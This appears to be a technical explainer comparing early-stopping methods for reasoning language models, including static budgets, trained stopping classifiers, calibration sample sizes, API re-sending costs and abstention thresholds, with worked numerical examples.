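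2. Let the model reason to the end on each question, and record its provisional answers at the checkpoints.
3. Train a stopping rule on the training set.
4. Use the calibration set to find the static budgets and thresholds that keep the lost-correct risk below a target, such as 5%.
5. Deploy the cheapest of these at the prices the service actually pays, or full reasoning if none is cheaper.

Most papers measure a rule's savings against full reasoning. This comparison also includes a static budget with the same risk target, which is much harder to beat. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, static budgets saved an average of 20.5% of tokens, and the trained rule saved 22.7%.

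### Counting lost questions

The lost-correct risk R is the share of all questions that full reasoning answers correctly but early stopping gets wrong. Early stopping can also correctly answer questions that full reasoning gets wrong. If G is the share of these questions, accuracy drops by R − G, so a limit on R also limits the drop.

Suppose full reasoning answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and stopping early under a rule makes 40 of those answers wrong but corrects 15 others. Accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, but the lost-correct risk is 4%.

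The operator also has to decide which answer represents full reasoning, and the safer choice is the answer users would otherwise receive. Dong and colleagues mainly use a provisional answer requested at the end of the trace, which works badly for models that solve the problem in their response. For the 7B distilled Qwen model on GSM8K, these provisional answers were 6 points less accurate than the model's own responses. Using the responses as the reference instead lowered the static budget's savings from 16.5% to 9.4% and raised the trained rule's from 8.2% to 19.6%, so the trained rule now saved more.

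### A budget, a trained rule and an activation rule

The candidate static budgets are 128 tokens apart up to 1,024 tokens and 256 apart after that. Each needs only one request for an answer, made where the trace is cut.

The trained rule, LearnStop, requests a provisional answer at up to 14 checkpoints. At each one, a logistic regression combines eight numbers:

- two for the position in the trace;
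- two for the probabilities and entropy of the answer's tokens;
- three for agreement with earlier answers;
- one for the density of words such as "wait".

LearnStop is therefore a white-box rule, although six of its eight inputs need only text and a token count.

HiddenStop, the activation rule, compresses the last token's activations at one layer to 64 numbers and applies a logistic regression to them. It prompts the model for an answer only after its stopping condition is met.

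Dong and colleagues train both classifiers to predict whether stopping is safe. A checkpoint is safe if the provisional answer is correct, or if full reasoning gets the question wrong anyway. A classifier trained only on correctness learns to let the model keep reasoning on questions it will never solve, which wastes tokens. With the correctness label, LearnStop saved 3.6 to 9.7 points less on GSM8K and MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The correctness label did better in only three of the 15 combinations.

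### How many calibration questions a threshold needs

The test applies Learn then Test, the method Wu and colleagues used for Thought Calibration, to lost questions. At 95% confidence, a candidate passes if p, the probability of losing this few or fewer calibration questions when the true risk is 5%, is at most 0.05. With no losses among n questions, p is 0.95ⁿ. That is 0.051 for 58 questions and 0.0485 for 59, so passing requires at least 59 questions. With 250 questions, a candidate can lose at most 6 and still pass.

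The tests again run from strict candidates to loose ones, which for static budgets means from long to short. Fixing this order and stopping at the first failure keeps repeated testing from increasing the chance of error. Testing static budgets and LearnStop together splits the allowed 5% chance of error between them, which raises the minimum to 72 questions.

A small calibration set can reduce token savings. On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, only 99 questions were available for calibration. LearnStop alone was allowed to lose one of them and saved 19.2% of the tokens. When it shared the error allowance with static budgets, no losses were allowed, and the procedure saved 7.6%.

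The choice of risk target matters at least as much as the choice of rule. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, raising the target from 5% to 15% increased LearnStop's saving from 50.6% to 68.9% but lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 85.1%. Full reasoning reached 96.8%. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the rule that saved more switched between LearnStop and the static budget at least once as the target rose from 5% to 20%.

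### The price of asking for an answer

A request for a provisional answer adds a few output tokens. It may also require sending the question and the trace to the model again, once to get the answer and once more to resume the reasoning. If the model stops at token B, Dong and colleagues calculate the cost as

c = B + Σℓₖ + p × [Σ(P + Bₖ) over all requests + Σ(P + Bₖ) over all but the last]

Here ℓₖ is the length of the k-th provisional answer, Bₖ is the position of the k-th request, P is the length of the question, and p is the price of one re-sent token relative to one output token. This price is zero if the software can branch from its stored computation for the trace.

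In the question about Allen's age, Qwen3-32B had the correct answer at 512 tokens and repeated it at 768. Stopping at 768 takes six requests, at 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens, which return 28 tokens of answers in total. If re-sent text isn't counted, the rule uses 768 + 28 = 796 tokens, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning.

Suppose the question is 60 tokens long and each re-sent token costs a quarter as much as an output token. The six requests re-send 2,408 tokens and the five resumptions re-send 1,580, which adds 997 to the cost and brings it to 1,793. A static budget of 512 tokens needs only one request and no resumptions, so it costs 512 + 5 + 0.25 × 572 = 660.

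| Price of re-sent text, relative to output | Stop at 768 after six requests | Static budget of 512 | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 796 | 517 | 1,065 |
| 0.025 | 896 | 531 | 1,065 |
| 0.25 | 1,793 | 660 | 1,065 |

At the highest price per check, stopping early costs 68% more than letting the model finish. If the rule also checked at 1,024 tokens and never stopped, the total cost would be about 2,840.

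The static budget looks best here because 512 tokens happens to suit this question, but in practice the operator has to use the same budget for questions that need thousands of tokens.

Current prices are close to the ones in this example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists input at $10 per million tokens and output at $50, a ratio of 0.20. Input already stored in the cache costs 0.02 times the output price, but writing it there costs 0.25 times the output price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists input at $8 and output at $40, also a ratio of 0.20, with cache reads at 0.005 times the output price. Neither service lets customers resume a cut trace, so these prices only indicate what a more open service might charge.

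On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the two Qwen3 models, LearnStop with 14 checkpoints lost its advantage over the static budget once re-sent text cost between 0.026 and 0.079 times as much as output. At 0.20 times, it would have no advantage in any of the 15 combinations.

Using fewer checkpoints lowers the cost of checking but gives fewer chances to stop early. With four checkpoints, the break-even price for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K rose from 0.079 to 0.34. In the same setting, even with free re-sending, LearnStop saved only 23.7% with two checkpoints, compared with 50.6% with 14. An operator can enter several schedules as separate candidates and choose among them using the calibration questions.

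The software should also end each provisional answer at the first line break. This kept answers to an average of 4 to 11 tokens, whereas some models otherwise added explanations and used up to 43. When Dong and colleagues counted every request as using the maximum of 48 tokens, LearnStop's saving for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K fell from 45.7% to 23.8%, below the static budget's 33.1%.

Running time depends on different factors than billing does. On a self-hosted Qwen3-8B, LearnStop's time per generated token was almost the same as for full reasoning. Switching off the reuse of stored computation raised that time by at most 4%, because a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. Reprocessing the trace therefore probably doesn't fully explain DEER's slow results in the SpecExit tests.

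The best rule for shortening the longest waits depends on the questions. On MMLU-Pro, 90% of requests finished within 48 seconds with the static budget, 63 seconds with LearnStop and 139 seconds with full reasoning. On MATH-500, the static budget barely reduced this time, from 119 seconds with full reasoning to 117, while LearnStop reduced it to 86.

### Savings by level of access

The table gives the tokens saved by Qwen3-8B at a 5% risk target. The answer-matching rule stops after enough identical provisional answers in a row.

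| Rule | What it reads | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500, re-sent text at 0.25 | MMLU-Pro, re-sent text at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static budget | Token count | 13.7% | 31.1% | 7.1% | 22.5% |
| Matching answers | Provisional answers | 9.6% | 17.3% | not reported | not reported |
| LearnStop | Text and token probabilities | 25.2% | 26.0% | 0% | 0% |
| HiddenStop | Hidden activations | 14.1% | 18.9% | 9.5% | 14.7% |

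Deeper access to the model did not produce larger savings. The activation rule roughly matched the static budget on MATH-500 and did worse on MMLU-Pro. It beat LearnStop only when re-sent text was expensive, because it makes a single request.

That result is weak evidence about activation rules in general, because HiddenStop is one linear classifier on one layer of one model, tested on two benchmarks. Its AUC on the training questions was only 0.69 for MATH-500 and 0.73 for MMLU-Pro, and trying other layers or adding the token count helped little. Fu, Peng and colleagues found that a probe on four layers lost much less accuracy than one on the last layer, so a stronger classifier might well change the ranking.

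The static budget led on MMLU-Pro for all four models, by 4.4 to 14.3 points, largely because of questions that full reasoning gets wrong. These made up 18–41% of the benchmark, depending on the model, compared with 3–8% for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Stopping early on such questions can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a static budget cuts every long one short. LearnStop often lets them run because the model never becomes confident. The lead for Qwen3-8B is uncertain. When Dong and colleagues generated new traces twice, LearnStop was 3.4 points ahead one time and 2.9 behind the other.

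LearnStop saved more than a static budget on GPQA-Diamond, although that benchmark also has many unsolved questions. For a tenth of the questions that the Qwen3 models eventually solved, the answer became reliably correct only after 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A static budget has to be large enough for those questions, so it saved less than 5%.

Rules that use only one signal did worse. Four of them (based on confidence, entropy, a jump in confidence and matching answers) saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations when the researchers tested them together. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer needs a very strict threshold to keep losses below 5%, and a rule with such a strict threshold rarely stops the model.

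### What the probability features contribute

Without its two probability features, LearnStop could be run on text alone by an operator who controls the trace. On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, removing these features lowered the saving by 9.7 points on average, from 37.6% to 27.8%. The static budget saved 24.9%, so most of LearnStop's advantage over it in these tests came from the probabilities.

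On MMLU-Pro, removing the probabilities from the classifier's inputs raised the saving for all four models, by 1.1 to 7.2 points. The static budget still saved more for three of the four. A classifier given only the position in the trace did about as well as the full LearnStop, or better, for three of the four models.

### Labelled data and the alternative of retraining the model

Dong and colleagues trained LearnStop on about 500 questions per benchmark. With only 50 questions, its lead over the static budget fell from 17.0 points to 15.0 for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, and from 11.5 to 4.3 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. Where LearnStop was ahead, it took 2,170 to 5,210 requests to save as many tokens as the full training set had used. This doesn't count the resources needed to find the correct answers, which may be much greater.

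An operator can use the procedure to choose between LearnStop and a static budget on calibration questions. Choosing this way saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than always using either one. Except in the case with 99 calibration questions, the average saving was at most 4 points below the better option's at each of the three prices in the age example.

Operators who can change the model should also consider one trained to reason less. AdaptThink-7B, a version of the 7B distilled Qwen model fine-tuned to skip unnecessary reasoning, used 36% fewer tokens than its base model on GSM8K and 56% fewer on MATH-500, without lowering accuracy. The best stopping rule on the base model saved 20% and 25%. But on MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink saved less than the static budget and lost 9.5% of the questions. Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee any limit on the risk.

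### When the questions change

Dong and colleagues tested what happens when users' questions no longer resemble the calibration questions by calibrating rules on one benchmark and using them on another, for 44 pairs of benchmarks. The static budget and LearnStop each exceeded the 5% risk target in 18 pairs.

Moving from short traces to long ones caused nearly all of these failures. With Qwen3-8B, rules calibrated on GSM8K lost about 22% of the questions on MATH-500. In the worst case, a static budget lost 51%. LearnStop also failed, even though it examines each question separately.

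Moving a stopping rule from a benchmark with long traces to one with short traces was usually safe, but it saved less than it could have. Static budgets moved this way saved 6.7% on average, whereas a budget calibrated for the new benchmark would have saved 24.3%.

Repeating the calibration on the new benchmark brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 pairs, even though LearnStop kept its old classifier. Retraining the classifier is a separate decision. With the Qwen3 models, the old classifier still saved slightly more than the static budget (23.1% against 21.1%), and retraining raised that to 28.2%. With the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the static budget saved more both before and after retraining.

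The operator can't tell from the returned answers that the risk has risen, because they don't show what the model would have answered with full reasoning. The operator has to let the model finish on a sample of live questions, find the correct answers and count the losses. These tests switched between whole benchmarks, a bigger change than most services face from week to week. Dong and colleagues didn't test a method for detecting when the questions have changed.

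### A second threshold for giving up

The procedure so far always returns an answer. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang and colleagues add the option to return none, for questions that the model seems unable to solve. An upper threshold stops the model when it is confident, and a lower one stops it when its confidence is rising too slowly. The lower threshold increases with the number of tokens w:

λ(w) = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(w − sB)))

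B is the maximum length of the trace, and l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold. c sets how steeply the threshold rises, and s sets where in the trace it rises. In an invented example, B is 10,000 tokens, l is 0, u is 0.9, c is 0.001 and s is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.04 at 2,000 tokens, 0.45 at 5,000 and 0.86 at 8,000, so a model with a confidence of 0.40 can continue at 2,000 tokens but has to give up at 5,000.

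Each threshold has its own measure of risk. The upper threshold's risk is the share of questions on which the model stops with a wrong answer. This includes questions that full reasoning would also get wrong, so a 5% target here is stricter than a 5% lost-correct risk. The lower threshold's loss is the share of the current and remaining checkpoints at which the model would have had the correct answer. If the model gives up with ten checkpoints left, counting the current one, and would have been right at four of them, the loss is 0.4.

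The researchers mixed AIME and GPQA questions to vary how many Qwen3-8B could solve. The lower threshold added little when the model could solve three quarters of them. When it could solve half or fewer, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the limit, so adding the lower one saved tokens at similar accuracy. Giving up counts as a wrong answer in these accuracy figures.

The calibration is less efficient than Learn then Test with a binomial count because it adds a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured risk, where n is the number of questions and δ is the allowed chance of error. For 50 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 17 percentage points, so no rule can meet a 5% target even if it makes no mistakes. A rule that makes no mistakes would need 600 questions to meet that target, compared with 59 using the binomial count. When Dong and colleagues used the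 inequality behind this margin for LearnStop, its average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

The margin does protect against unlucky samples. When Wang and colleagues chose thresholds without it, risk on new questions often exceeded their targets. Adding the margin kept risk below the target even when thresholds were transferred between AIME and GPQA, probably in part because the margin was so wide. The lower threshold was still fragile when test traces were longer than calibration traces, since its shape depends on trace length.

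*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) describes a simpler way to withhold doubtful answers. The model answers once within a hard token limit, and the system returns the answer only if the probabilities of its tokens pass a calibrated test. The test limits the share of wrong answers that users receive, but it doesn't shorten the trace any further.

### Stopping without calibration questions

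Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, propose a rule that needs no labelled questions. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at every checkpoint that a signal will exceed its recent trend. The gambler's wealth after t checkpoints is

Eₜ = (1 + λ₁φ₁)(1 + λ₂φ₂) … (1 + λₜφₜ)

where φᵢ is how far the signal is above a slow moving average and λᵢ is the stake, between 0 and 0.5. The best signal in their tests was the number of identical provisional answers in a row. The rule stops the model when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is a level that the operator chooses. If the signal beats its trend by 0.4 each time and the stake stays at 0.5, wealth grows by 20% per checkpoint. At a level of 0.1, the rule then stops the model at the 13th checkpoint, when wealth passes 10. A second gambler bets that the signal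 will fall, and the model gives up if that one wins.

If the signal has no tendency to exceed its trend, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however often the rule checks. But matching answers tend to accumulate as a model reasons, whether or not they are right, so the guarantee limits only false alarms about the signal and does not limit how often the answer is wrong.

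Lee and colleagues state this limitation and measure its effect on 12 combinations of model and maths benchmark. Early answers lost an average of 26% of all questions at a level of 0.1 and 13% at 0.01. They also derive a bound that allows for a drifting signal by multiplying the level by a constant. They measured that constant at 158 to 1,118, so even at a level of 0.01 the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

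The rule compared well with *Conformal Thinking*. When both were allowed to give up and to use at most half the tokens of full reasoning, the rule reached 57.4% accuracy and the best version of *Conformal Thinking* reached 44.1%, compared with 72.6% for full reasoning. With giving up disabled, the gap narrowed, with the rule at 56.7% and *Conformal Thinking* at 54.5%. *Conformal Thinking* was at a disadvantage in these tests because it had only 50 calibration questions, which made its safety margin wide.

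Requesting an answer after every paragraph also adds 45–85% to the tokens of a full trace. If the requests are spread evenly, the rule has to stop the model before it has written 54–69% of the trace to save any tokens. An operator who needs to limit the number of answers lost to early stopping still needs labelled questions, at least to find out which level is strict enough.

### Which rule to try first

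The table assumes a 5% risk target and short answers that software can grade. Dong and colleagues limited provisional answers to 48 tokens, which was already too short for many answers in a word-sorting task, so their results don't extend to essays or whole programs.

| Access | Questions | Price of re-sent text, relative to output | First choice | Main reason or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed API with a hidden trace | Any | Any | Effort setting | The provider doesn't allow the control these rules need |
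| Raw trace and partial traces, but no probabilities | Any | About 0.20 | Static budget | It makes one request and never resumes |
| Raw trace and partial traces, but no probabilities | Free-form maths | 0.02 or less | Static budget, tested against a text-only LearnStop | LearnStop's lead without probabilities was about 3 points when re-sending was free |
| Self-hosted model | Free-form maths | 0 | LearnStop with 14 checkpoints | It saved 10–17 points more than a static budget with Qwen3, but not with models distilled from R1 |
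| Self-hosted model | Multiple choice across many subjects | 0 | Static budget | It saved 4–14 points more than LearnStop on MMLU-Pro |
| Self-hosted model | Hard questions, some with very late answers | 0 | LearnStop, with well over 100 calibration questions | A static budget saved less than 5% on GPQA-Diamond |
| Self-hosted model that must reprocess the trace at each request | Free-form maths | 0.25 | Activation rule or static budget | The activation rule led by 2.4 points, on one model |
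| Self-hosted model | At least half beyond the model's ability, and "no answer" is acceptable | 0 | Upper and lower thresholds | The lower threshold needs recalibration if traces get longer |
| Any | Fewer than 59 with known answers | Any | Full reasoning | No early stop can pass the 5% test |
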